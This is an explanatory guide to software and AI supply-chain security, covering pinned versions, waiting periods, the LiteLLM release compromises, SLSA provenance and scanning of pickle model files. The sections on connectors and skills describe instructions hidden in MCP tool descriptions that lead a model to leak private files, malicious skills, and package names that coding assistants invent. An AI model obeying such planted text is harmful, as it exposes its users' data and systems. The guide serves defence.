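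A single infection can lead to a large theft. An infected version of Nx Console, a code editor extension, was available for about 18 minutes in May 2026. According to GitHub's account, relayed by SANS Internet Storm Center, it led to the theft of about 3,800 of GitHub's internal repositories. Some malicious releases stay available for more than half an hour. Mistral AI's *TanStack supply chain attack affecting Mistral SDK packages* (2026) reports that the TanStack attack reached a developer's device and led to malicious versions of the company's own packages, which stayed public for about three hours.

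### Pinning with hashes

Pinning would have kept 1.26.1 out of the insurer's daily builds. A build that specifies `agent-framework==1.26.0` keeps installing 1.26.0, while one that specifies `agent-framework>=1.26` installs the newest version.

Pinning one package doesn't pin its dependencies, so the insurer should pin all 141 packages in a lockfile, together with the hash of each file. One version can include several files for different kinds of machine, and an attacker with publishing rights may be able to add another. The installer will reject the added file if its hash isn't in the lockfile. With the `--require-hashes` option, pip also refuses to install anything, including an indirect dependency, for which the team has recorded no hash.

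A pinned package doesn't receive security fixes until someone updates the lockfile, and each update could let in a malicious release. Many teams use a program that proposes every new version and tests it automatically. The test installs and runs the new version before anyone has approved it, often on a build server that holds credentials, so pinning doesn't protect that server even though it still protects the finished product.

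### Waiting periods

A team with a waiting period installs a new version only after it has been public for a set number of days. A seven-day wait would have kept out the Agent Framework and Tensorlake releases and both sets of Mistral packages, because the registries removed them within hours. The npm installer pnpm can require a minimum release age, and the Python installer uv can ignore everything published after a given date.

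In November 2025 the security engineer William Woodruff examined ten well-known supply-chain attacks and found that in eight of them the malicious release was available for less than a week. He picked the ten cases himself, so they can't give a precise rate, but the incidents of 2026 fit the same pattern.

Waiting works less well against patient attackers. In 2024 malicious versions of XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool, were public for about five weeks, so a seven-day wait would not have avoided them. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found them while investigating why his logins had become half a second slower.

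Waiting a week to install new releases should still help against most malicious packages even if every company does it, because security companies scan new releases without waiting for a customer to install them. Tensorlake's release had perhaps a dozen downloads when researchers caught it. These companies scan as part of their business, though, and nobody guarantees that they will cover every small package the insurer needs. The common objection that waiting only works if others don't has some force for attacks like the one on XZ, which came to light through use. If nobody installed such a release for a week, the attack might go unnoticed until the eighth day.

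### An internal mirror

A mirror is a package store that the insurer runs. Developers and builds install from the mirror, and only the mirror fetches from PyPI or npm. One administrator can then enforce the waiting period for the whole company instead of relying on 50 teams to set the right option. The mirror's logs also show within minutes whether anyone installed 1.26.1. Builds continue if PyPI is unavailable or a maintainer deletes a package.

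A mirror that copies each new release immediately and keeps it will go on distributing a malicious version after PyPI has deleted the original. The administrator should therefore apply the waiting period at the mirror and remove anything that the registry quarantines.

If a mirror falls back to the public registry, an attacker can impersonate the insurer's private packages. For a private package called `claims-tools`, the attacker can publish a package of the same name on PyPI with a higher version number, and some installers will prefer it. In 2021 the researcher Alex Birsan used this method, with permission or under reward programmes, to run code inside more than 35 companies, including Apple and Microsoft. The administrator can prevent this by reserving the company's own package names, so that the mirror never looks for them in the public registry.

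### Exceptions for urgent fixes

Waiting seven days for a new feature costs almost nothing, but waiting seven days for a security fix can be worse than not waiting at all. If criminals are already exploiting a flaw in the gateway library, the insurer knows of a real danger, while the chance that the new release is malicious is small. The insurer therefore needs a way to skip the wait that works within an hour. A workable procedure has four steps:

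1. A developer names the vulnerability and confirms that the claims assistant uses the affected version.
2. A colleague finds the announcement somewhere other than the package's own page, such as a public vulnerability database. An attacker who controls the page can describe any release as an urgent fix.
3. They compare the new version with the old one. A fix for a date error that also adds a `.pth` file is suspicious. Nobody can do this for 141 packages every week, but it is feasible for one.
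4. An administrator exempts that single version, and the exemption lapses when the version is seven days old.

Some tools already make this distinction. Dependabot, GitHub's program for proposing updates, lets a team set a waiting period for ordinary updates that doesn't apply to security updates. This saves time, but a person still has to carry out the second and third steps for each proposed update.

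If exceptions become frequent, the rule has stopped working. A team that requests ten exceptions a month probably has too many dependencies or too long a waiting period. It is better to set a three-day wait that everyone follows than a fourteen-day wait that people get around.

### Isolated builds and blocked connections

Some malicious releases will pass every check, so the insurer has to limit what they can do. Paulsen advises deleting the build environment after each job, setting its credentials to expire within an hour, and blocking outbound connections to any address that isn't on an approved list.

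The insurer can go further by splitting the build into two jobs. The first installs the packages and runs the tests without any credentials, so credential-stealing malware in a package would have none to steal. The second has the credential for publishing the finished program but never runs the packages.

This arrangement doesn't cover the finished program. A `.pth` file that arrived during installation stays in the program, and its code runs when the claims assistant starts, with access to the assistant's real credentials. The insurer therefore has to restrict outbound connections from the running assistant as well. The list of approved addresses can be short, since the build needs only the mirror and the assistant needs only the inference provider, the document connector and a few internal systems.

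Blocking connections would have stopped the Agent Framework theft. Read found that the code sent everything to one fixed address in a single message and didn't try again if that failed. The TanStack attackers had prepared for this defence. Their code could send stolen data through GitHub, among other routes, according to Infosecurity Magazine, and many builds need GitHub. Restricting a build to the internal mirror closes that route too, but AI packages often download models or extra files during a build, and somebody has to add those to the mirror first.

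The next table compares three measures on four cases. The fourth case is `@validate-sdk/v2`, an npm package whose functions are described as checking data but steal secrets. ReversingLabs has detected malicious versions of it since October 2025.

| Case | Installation scripts switched off | Seven-day wait | Only approved connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Framework | No effect, because the code ran when Python started | Stops it | Stops the theft |
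| Tensorlake | Stops it | Stops it | Stops most of it, but the code could still spread if the build may upload to npm |
| AsyncAPI | No effect, because the code ran at import | Probably stops it | Stops the theft unless an approved address can receive the data |
| `@validate-sdk/v2` | No effect, because the package's own functions steal | No effect, because it was public for months | As for AsyncAPI |

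### Package names that coding assistants invent

Language models that write code sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. An attacker who learns which names the models invent can register one and wait for developers to install it, a trick known as slopsquatting.

In *We Have a Package for You!* (2025), Spracklen and colleagues measured how often code-generating models recommend packages that do not exist. They gave 16 models Python and JavaScript programming tasks, based on Stack Overflow questions and descriptions of popular packages, and collected 576,000 code samples. They then checked the packages each sample needed against the registries' lists. Of 2.23 million recommendations, 440,445 (19.7%) were for packages that did not exist. The average was at least 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones.

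To exploit the package names that a model invents, an attacker needs names that come up repeatedly. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. In 43% of cases the same name came back all ten times, and in 39% it never reappeared. An attacker can therefore find repeated names by asking a model common questions and noting which invented ones recur.

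The models in that study date from 2024 or earlier. Newer assistants can check a package registry before answering, so they probably invent fewer names, but the problem hasn't gone away. In January 2026 Sonatype, a package-security company, reported that about 28% of some 37,000 upgrade recommendations from GPT-5 were for versions that didn't exist. Sonatype sells data that would correct such errors. An invented version is less dangerous than an invented name, because only the real package's publisher can upload it and the installation usually fails.

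In the same month, Charlie Eriksen of Aikido found that a made-up npm package name, `react-codeshift`, had spread to more than 200 GitHub repositories. A model had included the name in instructions it wrote for coding agents, and other people had copied them. Eriksen registered the name before an attacker could. An agent following such instructions may run the command without noticing, as a person might, that the package looks odd.

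The attacker has already published the package, so checking that it exists is no defence. Its age, download history and link to a real project are better evidence that it is legitimate. The insurer's mirror already deals with most of this risk, because it holds only approved packages and a waiting period keeps out newly registered ones.

Attackers also design real packages to appeal to coding assistants. ReversingLabs links `@validate-sdk/v2` to the North Korean group Famous Chollima, and judges that the campaign deceives coding assistants more effectively than it deceives people. In one case, a commit co-authored by Anthropic's Claude Opus gave the attackers access to the wallets of people who used an automated trading program. The insurer should therefore let a coding assistant propose a new package but have a developer decide whether to use it.

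### Connectors and skills

An agent acts through tools, and most tools come from other people. Two common kinds are Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers and skills. MCP is an open standard that Anthropic published in 2024. An MCP server is a program that uses this standard to offer functions to a model, such as searching documents or sending email. The insurer's document connector is an MCP server. A skill is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads when a task needs it.

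An MCP server on a developer's laptop is an ordinary program and can read whatever the developer can read. A server on a supplier's machines can access only what the agent sends it and whatever its credentials allow. In both cases, the model also reads the server's description of each function. An attacker can hide instructions in a description, such as telling the model to include the contents of a private file with each request. The model may comply even if the user never asks for that function.

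The same person can also publish several good versions before a bad one. In September 2025 the security company Koi found that the sixteenth version of `postmark-mcp`, an npm package for sending email from an agent, had added a line that sent a hidden copy of every email to the publisher. The previous 15 versions had worked properly, so an assessment of any of them would have found nothing wrong.

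Attackers also compromise tools whose publishers are honest. *MemTensor npm and PyPI Packages Compromised in Credential-Stealing Supply Chain Attack* (Zanki, 2026) describes how attackers took over an agent plugin and a Python package that give agents long-term memory. An attack may not even require a developer to install a tool. According to 404 Media's *Microsoft Hacked to Deliver Malware to Claude and Gemini Users*, researchers found that attackers had planted code in Microsoft's repositories that stole credentials when someone opened the code in a coding agent such as Claude Code. The insurer should let developers open unfamiliar projects only in an isolated environment.

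### How registries vet tools

Registries check much less than their users may assume. The official MCP registry verifies that a publisher controls the GitHub account or web domain in the tool's name. It leaves code scanning to the package registries and to companies that build their own catalogues, so a listing in the official registry is evidence of who published a tool but not of what the tool does.

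ClawHub, a public store of skills for the agent program OpenClaw, at first let anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old publish there. After researchers found hundreds of malicious skills in February 2026, it began sending every upload to VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many malware scanners. Scanners recognise known malicious programs well, but a skill can do harm through a sentence that tells the agent to download something. OpenClaw's developers acknowledged that some attacks would get through.

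### Counts of malicious tools

Estimates of how many tools are malicious vary widely. In 2025, Hasan and colleagues ran an automatic scanner on 1,899 open-source MCP servers and found signs of hidden instructions in 5.5%. In February 2026, the security company Koi examined all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub, and Snyk, another security company, scanned 3,984 skills from ClawHub and a second store and had people review the suspicious ones. The academic study *Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) covered 98,380 skills from two registries and observed the behaviour of suspicious ones to confirm which were malicious.

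| Count | Tools examined | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hasan and colleagues, 2025 | 1,899 MCP servers | Scanner warnings of hidden instructions | 5.5% |
| Koi, 2026 | 2,857 skills | Skills judged malicious | 341 (11.9%) |
| Snyk, 2026 | 3,984 skills | Malicious skills that reviewers confirmed | 76 (1.9%) |
| *Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild*, 2026 | 98,380 skills | Malicious behaviour that researchers confirmed | 157 (0.16%) |

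The highest rate for skills is about 75 times the lowest. Much of the difference comes from a few busy attackers. Koi attributed 335 of its 341 malicious skills to one campaign, so its 11.9% mostly reflects how many copies one group uploaded to a small store. The academic study traced just over half of its cases to a single actor. The rates also depend on the method, because a scanner warning isn't proof of malice and a test that runs a skill can miss behaviour that appears only under certain conditions.

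These figures show that attackers use these stores regularly and that anyone can publish there, which is reason enough for the insurer to bar its agents from choosing tools from a public store on their own. The figures don't measure the chance that a particular user installs a malicious tool, because popular tools account for most installations and attackers' uploads may have few users.

### Restricting the tools an agent can use

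In May 2026 the Australian Cyber Security Centre, CISA and partner agencies published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. They advise organisations to begin with low-risk tasks and not to give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. They also recommend assuming that an agent may behave unexpectedly, and prioritising containment and the ability to undo its actions over efficiency. A company that follows this advice will save less work at first because its agents can do less, but the caution is justified for an assistant that handles medical letters.

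The insurer can apply most of the rules for packages to tools. It keeps a list of approved tools, installs them from the mirror at a pinned version, and applies the waiting period to updates. A reviewer reads each skill in full, including its plain-language instructions, which is feasible because most skills are only a few pages long. The assistant has no permission to install anything. If the insurer later lets it send payments, a claims handler should approve only the larger ones, because a handler who sees 300 requests a day will soon stop reading them.

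Pinning doesn't work for the document connector, because its maker runs it and updates it without notice. The insurer can save the connector's function descriptions, check for changes each time the assistant starts, and stop the assistant if there are any. This catches instructions newly hidden in the descriptions, but the maker's servers can start behaving differently while the descriptions stay the same. The connector's credential should therefore give read-only access to only the policy documents, so that a compromised connector can't reach the claims files.

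## Securing the pipeline that builds and releases software

Waiting periods and pinned versions make the insurer less likely to install a malicious release, but only the supplier can prevent one from being published. The supplier has to protect every step between its source code and the package on the registry. In 2026 attackers compromised this process twice at LiteLLM, a gateway library, by different routes. The company behind the library published its own analysis each time, so the controls that suppliers usually rely on can be checked against two real attacks.

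### The credentials along the way

The table is based on a typical project that keeps its code on GitHub and publishes on PyPI. A branch is a separate line of work within a repository, and releases normally come from the main branch.

| Step | Credential | What a thief could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| A developer writes a change and uploads it | The developer's GitHub key or token | Submit code in the developer's name |
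| A second developer reviews it and adds it to the main branch | A maintainer's account | Approve the thief's own code |
| A build server tests the code and scans it for flaws | None needed, but the server may hold those for later steps | Use whatever the server holds |
| The build server makes the package | Permission to read the source code | Copy private code |
| The pipeline signs the package | A signing key | Put a valid signature on a malicious file |
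| The pipeline uploads the package | A publishing token for PyPI | Publish a new version without touching the source code |

The GitHub account that owns the project can change the rules for nearly every step of building and releasing the software, so an attacker who takes over that account may not need to compromise any others.

### March 2026: a security scanner steals the publishing token

Trivy is a free program from Aqua Security that searches software for known vulnerabilities, and many projects run it in every build. According to Trend Micro, attackers first broke into the Trivy project in late February through a misconfigured workflow (an automated job on GitHub). Aqua Security then replaced its credentials, but later said that it had not replaced them all at once and that the attackers might have seen the new ones.

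On 19 March the criminal group TeamPCP used a stolen service account (an account for a program instead of a person) to publish a malicious version of Trivy. Boost Security found that the group also altered 75 of the 76 version tags of Trivy's add-on for GitHub. A tag is a label, such as "0.30", that developers can move to different code, so projects that specified one of the altered tags also got the malicious code.

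LiteLLM's pipeline did not specify a version of Trivy, so its scanning step always installed the newest one, as JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* shows. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, name this as one of three causes. The other two were that all steps of the pipeline shared one environment and that long-lived publishing credentials were stored in its variables. As a result, the scanner could read the PyPI token even though it needed only the source code.

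On 24 March the attackers used that token to upload LiteLLM versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 to PyPI. Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* reports that the uploads bypassed the normal pipeline and had no matching tags on GitHub. Rankiteo's *LiteLLM and Berri AI* reports that LiteLLM's accounts had two-factor login, but a publishing token works without it.

PyPI quarantined the malicious LiteLLM releases after about 40 minutes. The discovery was partly luck, because a bug in the malware crashed a machine, according to the Mozilla.ai blog post *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*. The attackers still collected 153 GB of data, which the security firm Hudson Rock linked to 2,488 corporate domains, Help Net Security reports in *153GB of stolen credentials surface after LiteLLM supply chain attack* (2026).

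LiteLLM paused its releases and published the next version on 30 March from a rebuilt pipeline. According to Dholakia's *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM*, the project began running tests and scans in isolated environments, moved its release credentials to a separate repository, stopped using a stored token for PyPI and began signing its Docker images, which package the program with everything it needs to run. Releases also needed approval from an account tied to one laptop in the office, according to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*.

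### October 2026: a key that nobody revoked

These changes dealt well with the causes of the March attack. The next attack began outside the pipeline, in the Agent Platform, an internal tool for running coding agents. LiteLLM (2026) published its analysis on 23 October. The table follows the account of that analysis in The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026), with times in UTC.

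| Date | Event | Control that failed |
|---|---|---|
| 27 May | Staff accidentally put the platform's master key in a public repository | A check for secrets before publication |
| Soon afterwards | The team removed the file and listed the exposed keys, but did not revoke the master key | Revocation |
| 10 October | An attacker entered the platform with the key and took an unrestricted GitHub token belonging to the organisation's owner | Narrow permissions and a separate service account |
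| 10 October, 22:11 | The attacker ran workflows that collected the tokens of two engineers, then deleted the traces | Limits on what can start a workflow, and alerts |
| 21 October, 10:08 to 11:08 | The attacker overrode the protection of the main branch and pointed the pipeline at a lookalike repository | Rules that even an owner can't change alone |
| 21 October, 11:39 | One stolen token started the release of version 1.107.0 and another approved it | Approval by a second person |
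| 21 October, 11:53 | The attacker deleted the records of the release | Logs kept outside the owner's control |

Revoking the master key would have taken a few minutes and broken the attack chain. The team had removed the file, but anyone who had already copied the key could still use it, and it worked for 136 days. A supplier should therefore treat any key that has been public, even briefly, as stolen. It should also test the old key after revoking it, because listing a key for revocation does not show that anyone revoked it.

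Wiz put the number of downloads at about 49,000, using public PyPI statistics, according to The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026). As with the Agent Framework releases, mirrors and scanners probably account for some of these. Martin's *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (2026) reports that no affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach by 26 October.

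A researcher at the security company Upwind reported the attack 27 minutes after the release appeared on PyPI, but the package stayed there for another 77 minutes. If downloads were steady, about 36,000 of the 49,000 came after the report. It was around five in the morning in California, where the company is based. A supplier whose package gets millions of downloads a week needs someone on call who can withdraw a release at any hour.

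### Four release controls against the two attacks

**Short-lived identities.** PyPI implements this control through Trusted Publishing. Maintainers tell PyPI which repository and workflow may publish their package. At each release, GitHub gives the workflow a signed statement of its identity, and PyPI exchanges that statement for a token that expires within minutes. About 45,000 projects had adopted Trusted Publishing by November 2025, according to CryptoSlate's *Hackers sneak crypto wallet-stealing code into a popular AI tool*.

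Trusted Publishing would probably have stopped the March attack, because the scanner would have found no PyPI token that would still work five days later. LiteLLM had adopted it by October, but it did not stop that month's attack, because the attacker ran LiteLLM's genuine release workflow and PyPI accepted the upload as it was designed to.

**Isolated builders.** A supplier can run its scans and tests without access to its credentials, as the insurer can by splitting its own build into two jobs. This would have stopped the theft in March, because the scanner could have read only the source code, which was already public. Isolation did not help in October, when the isolated jobs worked normally but on the wrong source code.

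**Pinned build tools.** A pipeline that had pinned Trivy to a known version by its hash would have kept using the old, clean copy in March. Pinning the GitHub add-on by tag would not have been enough, since the attackers moved the tags. The supplier has to update its pins, and a scanner is useful only with recent vulnerability data. Trivy downloads that data separately, so a team can update the data daily and the program monthly. Pinning could not have helped in October, when no build tool was malicious.

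**Approval by a second person.** The March releases bypassed the pipeline, so nobody could approve or refuse them. In October the approval came from a stolen account. LiteLLM said it had relaxed its rule that week to release bug fixes more often, so that any two engineers could start and approve a release.

The office laptop might have stopped the attacker, but a token with the owner's powers might have been enough to change the approval rule too. One token led to the other two and also overrode the branch protection, so the controls were less independent than LiteLLM suggested when it wrote in its incident post that the attacker had to defeat "multiple independent security controls".

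A stronger approval requires the second person to touch a physical security key for each release, which an attacker with stolen tokens can't do remotely. The approver also needs to see what has changed, such as the release now coming from a different repository, because a request that only names version 1.107.0 looks routine. The drawback is delay, which is why LiteLLM relaxed its rule. Giving a second engineer a security key would have sped up releases without letting stolen tokens approve them.

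Suppliers could also block releases for a day after any change to the release workflow. The attacker first overrode LiteLLM's protections 91 minutes before publishing, at about three in the morning in California. An alert alone might have gone unread until the team woke up, whereas an automatic delay would have given them a working day to notice. The delay has to be set where the owner's account can't switch it off, or the attacker will disable it first.

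### Provenance records and the SLSA levels

A provenance record is a signed statement of which source and which process produced a file. It usually lists the file's hash, the build service, the source repository, the exact version of the code, and the build settings. The main standard is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body. SLSA grades how far a buyer can trust the record of a build.

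| Build level | What the supplier must do | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | Publish a provenance record for each package | Honest mistakes, such as building from the wrong branch |
| 2 | Build on a hosted service that creates and signs the record | Changes to the package or record after the build |
| 3 | Use a service that separates builds from one another and keeps its signing key away from the build steps | Forgery by a malicious tool inside the build |

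At level 1 an attacker can write a false record. At level 2 the March attackers would have had trouble producing a valid one, because they uploaded their files from outside the pipeline. A buyer who refused any release without one would then have rejected both versions. But LiteLLM did not publish such records at the time, so a missing record would not have looked suspicious. After March it planned to add them.

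The October release is a harder case because a level 3 service could have built it. These levels cover how a package was built, not whether its source code is good or whether the right person ordered the build. A later version of SLSA adds separate levels for source code, and the highest requires two people to review each change, but an attacker could have used stolen accounts to supply those reviews too.

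### A source repository one hyphen away

LiteLLM's code is in the repository `BerriAI/litellm`, but build records for the October image listed the source as `Berri-AI/litellm`, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year*. The genuine repository's code for version 1.107.0 was clean, but LiteLLM's own pipeline had fetched, built and signed the attacker's copy.

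A buyer who checked only for a valid signature would have accepted the image. To use a provenance record properly, the insurer has to do three things:

1. Verify the signature and confirm that the expected build service made it.
2. Compute the package's hash and compare it with the hash in the record.
3. Compare the source repository with the one in its own inventory, character by character.

The expected repository name has to come from the inventory, because an attacker may control the page that comes with the new release. A program should compare the names, since a tired person can miss a hyphen, and it should require an exact match. A loose pattern such as `Berri.*AI/litellm`, which allows any characters between "Berri" and "AI", accepts both `BerriAI/litellm` and `Berri-AI/litellm`.

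The comparison has limits. A build service can confirm which repository contains the workflow, but LiteLLM's workflow is in a separate release repository and fetches the code from elsewhere. If the workflow itself fills in the source repository's name, an attacker who controls the workflow could enter the correct one. An attacker with an owner's token could also put malicious code into the genuine repository, and the record would match. That would be riskier for the attacker, because anyone watching the public repository could see the code.

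### What the insurer can check from outside

**Signed releases.** LiteLLM's *Docker Image Security Guide* gives buyers the command to verify an image. Since 15 November, each release has had a short-lived certificate tied to its release workflow, so LiteLLM has no stored signing key for an attacker to steal. A public log records each signature. The guide tells buyers to accept only signatures from that exact workflow and branch. For older images, it advises trusting the previous key only if the image was published before the malicious release.

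The new method is better, but it would probably not have exposed the October attack, because the attacker altered the genuine workflow. Google's built-in check for cloud customers can't verify the new signatures, and Amazon's cloud doesn't check this kind of signature on its own, so the insurer may have to add the check to its own deployment process.

The insurer can check whether each release has a published provenance record and a matching version in the source repository. The malicious March releases had no matching version. The insurer shouldn't assume that its installer does either check.

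Outsiders can see very little of how a supplier secures its maintainers' accounts. PyPI has required two-factor login since 2024, so a supplier that mentions it is only meeting the minimum. The insurer can count the accounts allowed to publish, and can run Scorecard, a free tool that rates a public repository on points such as branch protection and pinned dependencies. LiteLLM uses Scorecard, but its releases run from a private repository, where outsiders can't see an approval rule change. Scanning a repository also wouldn't reveal an unrevoked key to another system. The insurer should ask a commercial supplier directly who can approve a release and what happens if the owner's account is stolen.

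The insurer should look at how the supplier found each incident, how fast it acted, and whether it fixed the cause. LiteLLM's record is mixed. Outsiders raised the alarm both times. The March advisory published by Openwall (2026) credits Callum McMahon of FutureSearch. But LiteLLM was unusually open, publishing a detailed and unflattering analysis within two days of the October attack. It also left its first account, which said that the tokens came from log files, online with a note that parts were wrong. A buyer should therefore wait for the final analysis before deciding what a supplier did wrong.

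LiteLLM also did much of what it promised in March, but it limited access mainly in the pipeline, and an owner's unrestricted token remained in a tool for coding agents. Ankura (2026) reported that no link had been established between the two attacks, so the second doesn't look like the result of failing to remove the first intruders. After an incident, it helps to ask any supplier which other systems hold a credential that can reach the release process.

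### Volunteer maintainers and who pays

LiteLLM is a company with paying customers and a director of security. After March it hired Google's Mandiant to investigate and another firm to review its code, and it began paying outsiders who report serious flaws. The insurer's hypothetical gateway library has only a few volunteers, who can't do the same.

Some controls cost little. Trusted Publishing is free and takes perhaps an hour to set up, GitHub runs builds for public projects on fresh machines at no charge, and security keys cost a few tens of euros each. The continuing work takes more time, because somebody has to update pinned tools, read alerts and respond to reports at any hour.

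A project with one maintainer cannot require approval from a second person, and recruiting a second person is risky. The attacker who put the backdoor into XZ Utils in 2024 had spent about two years helping its overworked maintainer and had gained the right to publish releases. A delay between building and publishing suits a single-maintainer project better, because it gives the maintainer time to notice a release she did not start.

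Suppose two volunteers each spend three hours a week on the continuing work. That is 312 hours a year, or about €22,000 at €70 an hour. Split among 500 companies that use the library, it would come to €44 each a year. Most companies pay nothing, because they get the same package either way. Alpha-Omega, a fund backed by large technology companies, and Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency pay for some of this work, but they concentrate on widely used components and are unlikely to choose a small gateway library.

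A supplier can also charge for safer distribution. The October attack did not affect customers on LiteLLM's private enterprise release. A few days later, LiteLLM (2026) announced a private registry that will deliver fixes for the most severe vulnerabilities before they are released to the public. It argued that attackers with AI agents can work out an attack from a published fix before users have upgraded, and it promised that all fixes will become public. The argument is reasonable, but users outside the registry will remain exposed for longer without knowing it, and any customer that receives a fix early could leak it. If access depends on payment, the added risk falls on users who don't pay.

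The insurer could pay for a commercial gateway, help fund the volunteers, or stop using a gateway. Its assistant calls one language model, with perhaps one more in reserve, so its own developers could write the connection in a few days. They would have to maintain it, but nobody outside the insurer could publish a malicious version. LiteLLM similarly sends requests directly to Mistral's service instead of installing Mistral's package, so the malicious version of that package that appeared in May did not affect LiteLLM.

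## Checking models and datasets from outside

The insurer could write its own gateway, but training an image model from scratch would cost far more than a claims assistant is worth. It has to use someone else's model and check it from outside. A team would normally check the file first, then the model's origin, the models it was derived from, its behaviour and its training data. The early checks take minutes and can rule out a model before anyone spends a week testing it.

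### The file: formats that run code when loaded

For years, most Python developers saved models with pickle, a general format for storing Python objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions that the loading program follows to rebuild the object. Some of these instructions import and call functions, which is necessary for rebuilding complicated objects. An attacker can use the same instructions to run a system command and take control of the machine when someone opens the model.

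Safetensors, a format from Hugging Face, removes this risk by storing no instructions. The file contains a table of names, shapes and positions, followed by the numbers. NCSC New Zealand and its partner agencies write that such formats rarely have significant downsides and recommend them wherever possible. But a safetensors file can still contain a backdoor, because a backdoor consists of ordinary numbers. Some models also come with their own Python code, which no weight format protects against. The popular Transformers library runs this code if the developer sets `trust_remote_code=True`.

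Pickle is still common. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories that were created between July 2025 and June 2026 and had more than 1,000 downloads a month. It found 9,544 pickle-based files in 929 of them (9.3%), including some from OpenAI, Nvidia and IBM.

A team that has to use a pickle file can open it with a restricted loader, which permits only approved functions. This is safer but breaks some harmless models. PickleBall, a research loader, failed on 51 of 252 harmless models. The team can instead use a scanner, which reads the file's instructions without running them. Qin and colleagues tested three existing scanners and their own, DITTO, on 959 harmless and 92 malicious files.

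| Scanner | Files it could read | Harmless files flagged | Malicious files missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| PickleScan | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% |
| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | 0% |

The last two columns count only the files each scanner could read, which makes ModelScan look better than it would if all files were counted. The three older scanners classify a file mainly by the names of the functions it imports, and harmless models use many of the same functions as attackers. DITTO traces what the file would do with each function and uses a language model to assess whether that looks like normal loading. It takes about four seconds per file, compared with a fifth of a second for the others.

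DITTO's figures probably overstate how well it would do elsewhere, since Qin and colleagues built both the scanner and the test set. The figures also depend on which language model DITTO uses. When the researchers switched to GPT-4.1-nano, it missed 24 of the 92 malicious files. An attacker could plant text in a file to mislead the language model. Qin and colleagues tried this in a preliminary test and DITTO caught it, but a determined attacker would try many versions.

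False alarms matter more on a hub, where malicious files are rare, than in a test. Suppose one pickle file in 1,000 is malicious. Among 100,000 files, PickleScan would flag the 100 malicious ones and about 28,700 harmless ones, while DITTO would flag about 700 harmless ones. The insurer can investigate a warning about one model, but a hub can't investigate 28,700 false alarms, and its users learn to ignore the warnings.

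Both the "Safe" and "unsafe" labels on Hugging Face therefore call for caution. Qin and colleagues inspected all 21 files in their sample that the hub had marked "unsafe" and found nothing malicious. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports that the hub labelled two test attacks in the Skops format "Safe", although none of its scanners supported that format.

The insurer's simplest rule is to accept only safetensors files. If a supplier can deliver only pickle, an administrator can convert the file once on a machine with no credentials or network connection, then delete the machine. She has to isolate the machine because converting the file means loading the pickle.

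### The origin: hashes, signatures and names

A program that asks a hub for a model by name alone gets the newest version. To get the version it tested, the insurer has to pin the repository's exact revision and compare the file's hash with its own record. Few developers seem to do this. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, looked for recurring patterns in 1,156 Python files that use models with security warnings, and found none that included a hash check or any other check of where the model came from. This is partly because the tools leave these checks to the developer. Hugging Face's library for loading datasets, for example, skips checksums of downloaded files by default to save time.

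A hash published on the same page as the model is weak evidence that the model is intact, because an attacker who can replace one can replace the other. A signature made with a key kept outside the hub avoids this problem. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) released version 1.0 of its model-signing tool in April 2025. A model usually consists of many files, such as several parts of the weights and a settings file, so the tool hashes each one, puts the hashes in a list and signs the list. Changing any file invalidates the signature. The publisher can sign with its own key or with a short-lived certificate tied to its identity. The buyer still has to know which identity to expect, and publishers don't have to sign their models.

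Attackers can exploit names on a model hub in two ways. They can register a name one letter different from a well-known publisher's and upload a copy of its model with malicious code. They can also wait for a publisher to delete its account, then register its name and upload a model under the old title. Any program that still uses the old name then downloads the attacker's file. In September 2025 researchers at Unit 42, part of the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed that this second attack worked through Google's and Microsoft's cloud catalogues of models. Pinning a revision makes such a program fail instead of loading the wrong file, and keeping a copy in the insurer's own store means the program doesn't need the hub.

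Attackers can also target the hub. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) reported that an intruder had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials that its services used. OpenAI later said that its AI agents had probably carried out the attack. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (applications that run on the hub), and verified that its packages and system images were clean.

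"No evidence of tampering" is weaker than "verified clean", but the hub probably could not have verified more than two million models in a few days. An insurer that had recorded the hash of its image model before July could download the file again and compare hashes. A team that first downloaded its model during the intrusion had no earlier hash, so it would have needed a signature from the publisher to check the file.

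Hugging Face also advised users to replace their access tokens and review recent activity. The advice matters most for companies that publish models, because someone with a stolen token could upload a new version of a model in their name. The insurer only downloads a public model, which normally needs no token.

### The ancestry: flagged models and their descendants

Publishers on Hugging Face can name the model they built a new one from. Nguyen and colleagues used these declarations to trace 16,977 models that Protect AI, a security company, had flagged by January 2026. The company's warnings cover code that runs when a program loads a model, code that runs when the model is in use, and backdoors built into the model's structure.

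Of the flagged models, 3,757 (22.1%) appeared in the code of 5,040 GitHub projects. Developers had fine-tuned 136 of them into 419 new models, which users downloaded 22,963 times in total. Protect AI had also flagged 43 of these new models. Of the 3,765 flagged models with a listed parent model, 57 had a parent that was also flagged.

A fine-tuned model can inherit a problem from its parent through the file format. One model for judging the tone of a text, with more than 655,000 downloads, had 24 fine-tuned descendants. Only four had moved to safetensors, and the others kept the older format. Most of the 24 had not been scanned.

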